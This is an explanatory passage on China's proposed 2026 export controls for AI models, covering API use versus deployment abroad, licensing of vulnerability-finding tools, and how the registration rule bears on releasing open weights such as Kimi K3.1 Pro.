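The draft exempts technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source technology may qualify for "automatic authorization". Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an API, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the commerce ministry's concern that malicious groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The draft would also require licences for some AI tools that find software flaws and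 ban exports of some that generate malicious code.

The rules are less clear about the first publication of a new model's weights. The weights aren't public until the developer posts them, and posting them makes them available abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk also says companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

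Part of China's proposed export controls already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained open-source rights. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

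So far, the change has not stopped large releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after registration began. If Beijing later refused to allow such a release, foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to wait for someone else to publish a better one. The lag would then depend much more on American developers such as Amazon, whose best open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed one.
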